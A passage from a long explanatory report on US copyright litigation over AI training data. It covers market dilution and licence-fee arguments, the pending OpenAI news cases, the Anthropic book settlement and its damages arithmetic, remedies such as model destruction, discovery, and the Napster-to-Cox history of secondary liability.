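Alsup dismissed market dilution in a few lines, and Chhabria thought it might win most cases. Their disagreement is easier to follow with the argument set out in steps:

1. The fourth factor covers any harm that copying does to the market for a work, even if no output resembles the work.
2. A model trained on books can write things that some readers will accept in place of those books.
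3. It can write them so cheaply, and in such numbers, that the books sell less.
4. The copying caused the loss, because a model trained without the books would have done less damage.
5. The loss is large enough to outweigh the transformative purpose of training.

Chhabria based the first step on the statute, which requires judges to consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for the work without specifying how that effect must come about. The Copyright Office took a similar view in a draft report on AI training released in May 2025, though it conceded that no court had yet adopted it.

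The objection is that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. A novelist may learn from two hundred thrillers and outsell them without owing their authors anything. On this view, the fourth factor counts lost sales only when the public gets the author's own expression from someone else. Alsup made the same point with his comparison to schoolchildren. Chhabria found that comparison inapt because no pupil can produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to write one.

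That reply shows that the harm could be large, but not that copyright covers this kind of harm, which is the point in dispute. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI cases, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such a speculative, collective harm. Sag concedes that "indirect expressive substitution" could count in appropriate circumstances, so even this opponent does not limit the fourth factor to copied passages.

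Whether readers accept AI-written books as substitutes is a question of fact, and the answer surely differs between kinds of work. Chhabria expected AI-written books to hurt the market for typical romance and spy novels more than the market for books by famous authors, whose readers want that specific author. He worried more about an unknown writer who could become the next Agatha Christie but might never get noticed in a crowded market.

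Causation may be the hardest step to prove. Suppose a romance writer sells 10,000 copies a year, and AI-written novels cut this to 8,000. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels would have cut sales to 8,500, the unlicensed copying caused only 500 of the 2,000 lost sales. If the developer had left out only this writer's books, the model would have been virtually the same, so copying those books caused almost none of the loss.

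The Supreme Court partly answered this in a 1994 case about a rap parody, when it told judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. A court can therefore consider the copying of all books together. But each author would then be relying on harm done mainly by the copying of other people's work, which is close to Sag's complaint about individual rights.

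This causal step weakens as models get better at learning from little or synthetic text. A developer could then show that it would have flooded the market even without the copying. Market dilution would still harm writers, but a rule about copying would not prevent it.

### The argument from lost licence fees

Copyright owners have a more familiar claim as well:

1. Harm to the market for a work includes the loss of licence fees that its owner could have earned.
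2. Owners sell licences for AI training, or soon could.
3. A developer that trains without a licence does not pay the fee.
4. Its copying therefore harms the market, which counts against fair use.

The charge of circularity is that counting the lost fee as a loss assumes the answer to the question the judge is trying to decide. An owner can demand a fee only for copying that needs permission, and fair use does not need permission, so a judge who counts the fee has already assumed that the copying is not fair use. If the argument worked in general, it would defeat every fair use, including a critic's quotation of a poem in a review, because the critic does not pay for a licence either.

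The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, has had a way to limit the problem since 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling photocopying licences, so the loss did not depend only on the judge's conclusion. Owners of training data can make the same argument by citing the roughly 280 content licences that AI companies had signed by April 2026. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief in the OpenAI cases that robust licensing markets for training exist and that harm to them counts.

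Sag responds that owners cannot control the market for transformative uses, even if somebody is willing to pay. Sag adds that a developer who buys a licence may be paying for something besides permission to train, such as convenient access to an archive or an end to the threat of a lawsuit, so the price does not prove that a wider market for permission exists. Finally, Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible because a developer cannot find and bargain with the owner of every web page.

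The point about transformative uses matters most because it makes the fee argument depend on the first factor. Texaco's case suggests that lost fees count if training has much the same purpose as the original work, but Alsup and Chhabria both held that they largely do not if training is transformative. In 2018, however, the Second Circuit ruled for Fox News against TVEyes, a service that recorded television news and let subscribers search for clips and watch them. The court found the service somewhat transformative, but it ruled for Fox partly because TVEyes had deprived it of licensing revenue. Training may look less like TVEyes than a search product does, since a trained model does not ordinarily deliver the original article, but a judge in New York cannot dismiss the fee argument simply by calling it circular.

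A developer that pays a publisher to avoid a lawsuit gives other publishers evidence that a licensing market exists, which makes it harder for the next developer to refuse to pay. Sag's point about what a licence really buys is meant to prevent this.

### The pending decision in the OpenAI cases

Judge Stein will have to decide several of these questions in the joined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, where both sides have asked for summary judgment. The news publishers' motion is limited to training. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

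OpenAI argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, was transformative for the reasons Alsup and Chhabria gave, and that *Ross* concerned a different kind of product. In a brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. OpenAI also contends that the publishers confuse pretraining with a separate web-browsing feature, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news.

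Twenty-four in 20 million is about one conversation in 830,000. If the count is right, ChatGPT is a very poor way to read the *New York Times* for free, and OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic and Meta, whose opponents could not show copied outputs. The count covers only what ordinary users received, so it doesn't measure how many articles the model has memorised, how often it paraphrases them closely or whether people read less news because they can ask a chatbot. Even if the publishers accepted the count, they could still argue that OpenAI needed permission to copy their articles for training.

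In their own brief, filed the same day, the publishers rely mainly on the purpose of the copying. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied articles to deliver news to readers, which is what the publishers do. They make this argument about both training and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up articles and bases its answer on them. They also point out that the companies copied whole articles, and that a defendant who claims fair use must prove there was no market harm.

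One of the publishers' arguments could help them on the purpose of the copying but hurt them on market harm. They say the companies' experts admitted that the models did not need news content to generalise. Under the Warhol decision, that weakens the companies' reason for copying the articles. But if a model trained without the articles would have been just as capable, copying them did little to create a rival to the publishers. The publishers do not face this problem with retrieval, because a chatbot cannot summarise this morning's article without obtaining it.

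OpenAI also defends how it collected the data. It says it used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose policy is to respect websites' instructions to crawlers, filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, and did not bypass paywalls. The publishers deny that leaving a page on the open web gives anyone permission to copy it. They say they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, and that copyright does not require owners to opt out. Even if Stein agrees with them about permission, OpenAI would still have its fair use defence.

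The outside briefs disagree about how to treat books from shadow libraries, a question that also divided Alsup and Chhabria. Sag would consider a file's source as part of market harm, not as a separate use. The Copyright Alliance thinks that knowingly taking pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. It considers both 2025 rulings on language models poor guides for Stein, and argues that training is not transformative and that, even if it were, this would not decide the case.

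Those two briefs are among the 56 that Stein accepted from outsiders. Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, among those supporting the plaintiffs. Rijo reports that OpenAI quoted 20 briefs on its side, including one from the US government, and that several dispute the market dilution theory. The number of briefs on each side has no legal weight.

The two sides finished their written arguments in November. On the 24th, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that Stein would next schedule a hearing and then decide the authors' case on agreed facts. The losing side will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, whose decision would bind trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. If the Second Circuit disagreed with the Third Circuit about how to identify the purpose of training, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take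 up the question.

### What a developer may do

The table is current as of late November 2026. "Allowed" and "barred" describe the outcome in the named case, which may not bind judges in other courts.

| Act by a developer | Position | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buy printed books, scan them and destroy the paper | Allowed | *Bartz*, provided that the files stay inside the company |
| Train a language model on books it bought | Allowed | *Bartz*; under the reasoning in *Kadrey*, evidence of market dilution could reverse the result |
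| Keep pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library | Barred | *Bartz* |
| Download pirated books solely to train on them | Undecided | Meta won on this in *Kadrey*, but Alsup doubted that it could ever be fair |
| Upload parts of pirated books while downloading through BitTorrent | Undecided | *Kadrey* left the claim open |
| Copy a rival's editorial notes to train a search tool that replaces the rival's product | Barred | *Ross*, an appellate ruling; Ross has asked for a rehearing |
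| Train a general-purpose model on news articles from the open web | Undecided | Pending before Stein |
| Look up news articles and use them to answer a user's question | Undecided | Pending before Stein |
| Train without a licence when the owner sells licences for training | Undecided | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected the claim for lost fees; Stein must also consider the Second Circuit's rulings on Texaco and TVEyes |
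| Offer a model that often recites protected books | Undecided | Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* involved such a model, and both judges relied on that |

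## How damages, court orders and disclosure put pressure on developers

Courts have yet to decide many questions about training, so a developer has to weigh what it would lose if a court ruled against it. It could owe damages for every protected work it copied. A judge could also forbid further copying or order it to destroy the copies it has, and discovery could expose its data sources long before any judgment. Damages have had the clearest effect so far. In August 2025 the threat of them led Anthropic to agree to pay $1.5 billion over downloaded books, two months after a judge ruled that its training was lawful.

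### How statutory damages add up

A copyright owner who wins can claim either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or statutory damages. The usual range for statutory damages is $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, which roughly means the developer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A developer that had no reason to suspect infringement may pay as little as $200. The jury or judge chooses the figure within these limits.

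A developer that infringed *N* works owes *N* × *a*, where *a* is the average award per work, no matter how many times it copied each one. If it copies one novel forty times while cleaning, storing and backing up its data, it owes one award for that novel.

For a single author, *N* is small. A novelist with five registered books could win at most $750,000, and at the minimum rate only $3,750, which would pay for less than two hours of the most expensive lawyer's time in *Bartz*. A class action makes *N* far larger. In July 2025, Alsup certified a class in *Bartz* for registered books in the two pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded, and the final list contained 482,460 works.

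The table shows what four possible awards per work would total for the works in that class and for the 10.8 million works that news publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing.

| Award per work | *Bartz*: 482,460 works | News publishers: 10.8 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million | $8.1 billion |
| $3,109, the average in Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | $33.6 billion |
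| $30,000, the maximum if not wilful | $14.5 billion | $324 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum if wilful | $72.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The largest totals are very unlikely. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over *Bartz* from Alsup, quoted his remark that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. She also noted that several courts think large class claims for statutory damages may violate due process, because the Constitution limits grossly excessive penalties. A judge might therefore reduce a verdict of tens of billions of dollars, but a developer cannot know in advance by how much.

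### Counting newspaper articles

Rijo reports that the publishers want damages for each article. The Copyright Act could reduce the number of works they can claim for, because it treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a printed edition of a newspaper is a compilation. If each edition contained 200 articles and the court made one award per edition, the 10.8 million works would become 54,000, and the minimum total would fall from $8.1 billion to $40.5 million.

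The publishers can answer that readers also find each article separately, on its own web page. Second Circuit rulings help both sides. In 2010 the court allowed only one award for a record album, although each song had its own copyright. In 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually.

Registration also limits the number of eligible works, because publishers cannot get statutory damages for articles they registered too late. But if OpenAI lost on fair use and a jury found wilful infringement, the maximum for even 54,000 works would be $8.1 billion.

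These rules had a large effect in *Bartz*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files but paid for fewer than half a million works. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* attributes the gap partly to duplicates and non-book files, and partly to the many titles not registered with the Copyright Office. The settlement counted works by registration number, and Martínez-Olguín overruled authors' objections to how it treated books registered as a group.

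### Why Anthropic settled after winning on training

Alsup's fair use ruling protected Anthropic's training but not its library of pirated books, and the class was suing over the library. Anthropic had therefore lost its main defence before the trial due in December 2025, though it could still contest who owned the copyrights, whether it had infringed wilfully and how much it should pay.

Let *w* be the probability that the class would win at trial and *a* the average award per work. Anthropic's expected payment was *w* × 482,460 × *a*, which exceeds $1.5 billion whenever *w* × *a* is more than $3,109. If the class had an 80 per cent chance of winning, an average award of $3,886, less than 3 per cent of the maximum for wilful infringement, would have made settling cheaper.

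Anthropic also had to consider outcomes much worse than the average. Even if the jury had found the infringement was not wilful, an award of $30,000 per book would have totalled nearly ten times the settlement. The company could have appealed, but a losing defendant usually has to put up a bond or other security to delay payment during an appeal.

Anthropic had a chance of escaping the class action because it had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review Alsup's decision to certify the class. Both sides had finished their written arguments when they settled. If Anthropic had won, *N* would have dropped from 482,460 to the few books of the named plaintiffs, eliminating nearly the whole claim. If it had lost, it could have faced a class that an appeals court had approved. Martínez-Olguín counted the pending petition among the risks that made the settlement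 fair to class members.

The pressure on Anthropic therefore came from pirated sources and a very large class together. A developer that had bought and scanned the same books would have had a good defence under *Bartz*, and if it owed no damages for each work, it would owe none in total, however large the class.

### What the settlement requires

Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion plus interest, in four instalments. According to the *Status Report* (2026) filed with the court by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two law firms for the class, Anthropic had paid the first three by 19 August, a total of $1.05 billion before interest. The last $450 million was due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of certain kinds of fundraising. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported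 on 20 November that the company's stock market listing had brought this date forward.

Owners claimed 449,731 works, or 93 per cent of the list. The first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. These payments are about $2,200 a work, roughly 70 per cent of the final sum. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher of a trade book normally split the money equally, which has angered many authors, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million before fees.

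The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which is 3.75 times what they would have charged by the hour. Lawyers in such cases may work for years and earn nothing if they lose, so the size of the fee helps determine whether anyone brings the next class action.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) puts the deadline at 30 days after final judgment, or when the company's legal duty to preserve the files as evidence ends. Other plaintiffs may need the files to prove what Anthropic took.

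### What it leaves open

In return, class members gave up their claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, including any copying for training. They kept their claims about Claude's past or future output and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims.

Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stresses that the agreement does not give Anthropic permission for future training. The agreement also does not stop the company from training on books it acquires lawfully, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* notes that it sets up no licensing scheme for such training. If Anthropic later buys a novel and trains on it, the novelist is in the same legal position as before the settlement.

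The settlement administrator received 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued. If all those works earned the maximum award, Anthropic would owe another $270 million, less than a fifth of what it is already paying. Other authors stayed in the class but objected that the payments were a "pittance", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026).

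Whether the sum is large enough to deter piracy depends on whether it is spread over the books paid for or all the files downloaded. Suppose that it costs $20 to buy and scan a book. If the payment for a pirated book is $3,109, piracy is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below about 0.6 per cent. But a developer that downloads a whole shadow library also gets millions of files for which it will probably never pay. Spread over Anthropic's seven million files, $1.5 billion is about $214 a file, and piracy is then cheaper if the chance of having to pay is below about 9 per cent. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because many of the files were duplicates that nobody would have bought, so buying the books would have cost less.

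The delay between downloading and paying makes piracy more attractive. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022 and did not start paying until 2025, when it was a far larger company. The settlement is less than 2 per cent of the $81.3 billion share offering that Entangled Text reported. A frontier developer of that size can afford such a settlement, but a start-up with the same library could not. The next developer may fare worse than Anthropic, because plaintiffs can now cite Alsup's ruling and the developer would find it harder to deny that it knew the risk.

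The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* observes that the deal closed the case without setting the precedent the industry feared. The settlement still gives other plaintiffs a starting price for negotiations.

### Injunctions

A developer that pays damages can keep the model it built, but an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, could prevent it from offering that model or training another on the same works.

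To get an injunction, an owner who proves infringement must also show that it has suffered harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship between the two sides justifies an order, and that an order would not damage the public interest. Courts have required this since a 2006 Supreme Court decision in a patent case against eBay.

To defeat a fair use defence, copyright owners argue that a market in training licences exists and that the developer should have paid. But strong evidence that their works have a market price makes it harder for them to argue that money cannot compensate them.

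The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2001, after freelance writers sued the *New York Times* and other publishers for putting their articles in electronic databases without permission. The writers won, but the Court said an injunction did not have to follow. The two sides could agree on payment, and courts could draw on existing licensing schemes if necessary. Judges could likewise let an AI developer keep its trained model and pay for continued use.

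A narrower injunction is more likely. A judge could forbid a developer to download from shadow libraries, or require it to block outputs that reproduce a particular publisher's articles. Such orders would burden a frontier developer much less than losing a model.

### Whether a judge could order the destruction of a model

The Copyright Act also allows a judge, as part of a final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. A folder of pirated novels clearly qualifies. To have a model destroyed, the copyright owner would have to show that the model's weights are themselves a copy or an article used to reproduce copies. In its December 2023 complaint, the *New York Times* sought the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its work.

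Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that weights can meet both parts of the legal definition of a copy:

1. The work must exist in a stable form. Weights are files on a disk, and they stay the same until somebody retrains the model.
2. Somebody must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from that form, if necessary with the help of a machine. If a researcher can extract a novel's text from the weights, they meet this condition, even if a filter on the public chatbot would have blocked the same text.

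They cite a 1998 Ninth Circuit decision about files that added new levels to the computer game Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained no pictures, only numerical instructions for which of the game's own pictures to put where. The court still found that the files infringed copyright.

The comparison with model weights is imperfect. Each of those files described one level in full, and the game produced that level whenever somebody ran the file. A model produces a novel only if it has memorised the text. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. The same weights might therefore count as a copy of a much-quoted bestseller but not of an obscure memoir, and each copyright owner would need evidence about its own work.

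Two European trial courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London judge held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Both rulings were open to appeal, and neither binds American courts.

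#### Whether later filtering can cure unlawful copying

Developers often respond to complaints by filtering a model's outputs. They can also try machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular training data. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that neither removes liability for unlawful copying, because the infringement was complete when the developer made the copy. They argue that this would hold even if the methods worked perfectly and the adjusted model behaved exactly like one retrained from scratch without the disputed works.

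They are right that deleting a copy does not undo an infringement, but their argument assumes that unauthorised training infringes. Alsup and Chhabria both held that the training before them was fair use, and if training is lawful, there is no infringement to cure. Filters that a developer installs before releasing a model can also affect the fair use decision. Alsup relied partly on the fact that no copied text had reached Claude's users. After an infringement, a filter may still reduce the damages or lead a judge to find an injunction unnecessary.

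Utsunomiya and colleagues' point about deterrence is more persuasive. If a developer that loses in court only has to delete its copies of the works, it keeps the abilities its model gained from them, as well as the time and money it saved by not buying or licensing them. They therefore want remedies that apply to the model itself. They cite Everalbum, a photo storage company. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' photos.

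Everalbum accepted that order in a settlement under consumer protection law, and its models were far smaller than a frontier model. Copyright plaintiffs have won nothing comparable from a frontier developer. One objector in *Bartz* asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, and Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the remedies available under the settlement.

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of the two pirated collections to train a commercially released language model. If that is true, deleting the released versions of Claude would not have removed anything learned from those files. The statement was never tested at trial because the case settled, and it is hard to reconcile with press accounts such as Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had used pirated copies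 to train Claude.

#### Why frontier models have survived

As of late November 2026, no US court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model over copyright. The simplest reason is that no court has entered a final judgment against a frontier developer for training. Anthropic and Meta won their rulings on training, and Judge Stein has not yet ruled in the case against OpenAI.

A judge who found infringement could still choose between remedies, such as awarding damages or ordering the model destroyed. One publisher's articles may make up well under 1 per cent of a model's training data, while hundreds of millions of people may use the model for purposes unrelated to news. Destroying the model to protect that publisher would be hard to justify if damages could cover the loss. The case for destruction would be stronger if the model were trained mostly on one owner's works,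 as some music or image generators may be.

Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy. Developers would regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. If a source later turned out to be unlawful, the developer would go back to the last checkpoint saved before the source was used and train again from there. This could work for a source added late in training. But developers usually mix their data, so text from a large source appears throughout training, and the last clean checkpoint might have had little more training than a new model.

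Lawsuits are also slow compared with the life of a model. The *Times* sued almost three years ago, and OpenAI has since replaced the models in the complaint. A court order wouldn't have much effect unless it also covered the newer models, and the publishers would need evidence that OpenAI had trained those on the same copies. The possibility of such an order may still help copyright owners negotiate settlements, because even a small risk of losing a current model is expensive.

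### What discovery has revealed

Much of what the public knows about developers' use of shadow libraries comes from lawsuits. In *Kadrey*, documents unsealed in early 2025 included messages in which Meta employees discussed LibGen as a pirated source. One engineer said that using BitTorrent on a company laptop did not feel right. According to an internal memo, Meta's AI team received approval to use LibGen after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

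In his ruling, Alsup gave a similar account of Anthropic, which had pirated books to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

This kind of evidence can increase both the award per work and the number of works in the damages formula. Messages showing that employees knew a source was pirated help prove that the infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum award per work fivefold. Records of what a developer downloaded can add works to the claim. In *Bartz*, the lawyers used catalogue data from the pirated collections to match files with registered books, and Martínez-Olguín acknowledged that their discovery work had uncovered the full extent of the alleged misconduct. Any author can now search the list of works on the settlement website. Without the suit, most authors on the list could not have found out that Anthropic had downloaded their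 books.

#### The ChatGPT logs

In the OpenAI cases, the plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for ordinary users, and only OpenAI had the conversations needed to find out. The court ordered the company to preserve its logs, including chats that users had deleted, and Judge Stein refused to overturn that order in June 2025, Law360 reported. The magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026, according to Law360's *In Re*, a running list of developments in the joined cases.

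The logs provided some of the best evidence so far about what a widely used chatbot copies. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in them, and this first result helped the defendant. An outside researcher testing ChatGPT with their own prompts could have shown that copying was possible, but not how often it happened in normal use.

Collecting this evidence compromised the privacy of people who were not part of the dispute. ChatGPT's users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their conversations, and removing names from a long chat about someone's health or work does not remove every identifying detail. A regulator studying the same question could also intrude on users' privacy, but it could collect one sample for everybody instead of having each group of plaintiffs request its own.

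#### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI deleted a set of allegedly pirated books, and the authors suing OpenAI, who believe it used the books for training, want to know why. The deletion would prove little if the books were no longer useful, but if OpenAI deleted them because its lawyers thought the copies were illegal, the authors could use this to argue that the infringement was wilful. A finding of wilful infringement would raise the maximum damages from $14.5 billion to $72.4 billion for a class with as many works as the one in *Bartz*.

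OpenAI argued that its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion were privileged, meaning legally protected as confidential legal advice. The magistrate judge rejected this on 24 November 2025 and ordered the company to share the messages. Law360 reported that a month later the authors asked Stein to leave the order in place.

A company that deletes a dataset may make it harder for copyright owners to prove what it copied, but the deletion can itself become evidence. A company must preserve relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so deleting is safest before then. This gives cautious developers a reason to keep fewer records from the start, which would also make it harder for safety inspectors to find out later what a model was trained on.

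#### Sealed filings and secrecy about data

Much of what discovery uncovers never becomes public. Courts usually issue a protective order that limits who may see a company's confidential documents, and plaintiffs' experts may inspect training data only under its terms. In *Bartz*, some filings stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, 19 days before the final deadline for leaving the class. Two objectors complained that this gave them too little time. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that members could learn enough from the published rulings on fair use and class certification to decide whether to leave.

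The settlement also prevented a trial, at which lawyers would have presented some of the evidence in open court. Its release of claims does not affect the protective order, which the parties can still enforce now that the case is over. Minnesota's tobacco settlement, by contrast, put the companies' documents online. An agreement with an AI developer could also require publication, but class members have little reason to bargain for it if the developer would pay them less in return.

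Lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their sources voluntarily. In February 2023, Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed its training data, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That July, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited the list in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition gives developers another reason for secrecy, so the suits may not explain the whole change. But copyright owners can sue more easily when a developer names its sources, because they don't have to find that evidence elsewhere.

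Utsunomiya and colleagues propose reducing this conflict with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use such a proof to show an auditor that it had left certain works out of its training data without disclosing the rest. In principle, Anthropic could have used one to support its statement about the pirated collections. The method would be less useful to an owner who does not yet know which developers to suspect, or to a regulator who needs to know everything that went into a model.

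## What the Napster and Grokster lawsuits did to file sharing

Record labels and film studios have already used damages, injunctions and discovery against file sharing, in which internet users copy music and films from one another's computers. They began suing the companies behind it in 1999 and had shut down most of the best-known services by 2011, but people went on copying.

Most of these cases concerned secondary liability, because users did the copying and the companies supplied the tools. The labels could not sue tens of millions of users, so they sued the companies. Engineers learned from each ruling which feature had made the company liable, and built the next service without it.

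### From the Betamax to Napster's index

The companies hoped to rely on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about video recorders. Universal and Disney had sued Sony because people used its Betamax machine to record television programmes. The Court held that a company may sell a copying device that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if it knows that some buyers will infringe. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor changed sides. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

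MP3.com could not use the Betamax defence, because it made the copies itself. In January 2000 it launched a service that let people listen online to CDs they already had. The company bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers, and customers could play an album after putting their own disc into a computer. Universal Music Group sued, and that spring Judge Jed Rakoff in New York rejected the fair use defence in *UMG v. MP3.com*, because the company had only moved the same recordings into another medium. He also held that the labels could refuse to license a new market or set their own terms for it.

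In September Rakoff found the infringement wilful and set damages at $25,000 per CD. MP3.com admitted to copying at most 4,700 of Universal's CDs, and for that number it would have owed $117.5 million. It settled with Universal for $53.4 million in November, and Universal's parent company bought MP3.com the next year.

Napster launched in June 1999. Its software sent the names of a user's music files to a central index on Napster's computers. When another user searched the index and clicked on a song, the file travelled directly between the two users, so Napster never held the music. Record labels sued that December in *A&M Records v. Napster*, and in July 2000 a trial judge in San Francisco ordered the company to stop the sharing of their music. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, then upheld most of it in February 2001.

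The appeals court agreed that Napster was not liable merely because people could use its system to infringe. But the index let the company find and block particular infringing files. If Napster knew of such files and did nothing, it was liable for contributing to the infringement. Under a rule called vicarious liability, it was also liable if it profited from infringement it had the power to stop.

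Napster tried to comply by filtering its index. It told the trial judge that it could block 99.4 per cent of the infringing material the labels identified, and she said this was not good enough. The service shut down in July 2001, and the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

Napster was bankrupt and could pay the labels very little. To get around this judgment-proof problem, music companies sued its backers in 2003. The defendants were the German media group Bertelsmann, which had lent Napster about $85 million, and Hummer Winblad, the venture capital firm that had led a $15 million investment in it. In 2006 and 2007 Bertelsmann agreed to pay $60 million to Universal, $110 million to Warner and $130 million to music publishers. The lawsuits also alarmed investors who had never put money into Napster.

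### Networks without a centre

Two of Napster's successors, Grokster and StreamCast, removed the central index. Grokster's software stored temporary indexes on some of its users' own computers. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one user to the next until it found the file. Neither company could see what people copied or stop them once they had the software. A trial court and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know about specific infringements while they could still prevent them.

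The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result in *MGM v. Grokster* on 27 June 2005. The Court left the Betamax rule in place but held that it does not protect a company that sets out to promote infringement. Under this inducement test, a distributor is liable for its users' infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that it meant them to infringe, even if its product also has lawful uses.

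Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies heavily on documents from discovery. StreamCast planned to capture Napster's users if a court closed that service, and its chief technology officer wrote, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Neither company had tried to filter out protected files, though the Court noted that this alone would not prove intent. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. A statistician hired by the studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted works.

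Grokster closed that November and agreed to a $50 million judgment. On remand, the trial court held that StreamCast had induced infringement (*Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, a law course page). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the suits, reports that iMesh, BearShare and Kazaa gave in to legal pressure and agreed to filter their networks (EFF, 2008).

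LimeWire, another decentralised service, ran for ten years before it closed in 2010. In May of that year a New York judge found that it had marketed itself to people known to share music illegally and designed its features to help them. In October she ordered it to stop distributing its software, and in May 2011 it settled with the major labels for $105 million.

Meanwhile, many users had moved to BitTorrent, an open protocol that anybody can build into a program. It needs no central index and no company to advertise it, so copying could continue even after the labels had won against each successive kind of company.

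### What *Cox* left of secondary liability

The labels next targeted internet providers. In 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music. Cox gave repeat infringers up to thirteen warnings. Ochoa reports that over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion.

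On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that verdict in *Cox v. Sony*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires proof that the company intended its service to be used to infringe, and that seven justices recognised only two ways to prove that intent. The company must have induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

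Lower courts had used a broader test for more than 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Part of the case against Napster rested on that test, so the labels would find it harder to win today.

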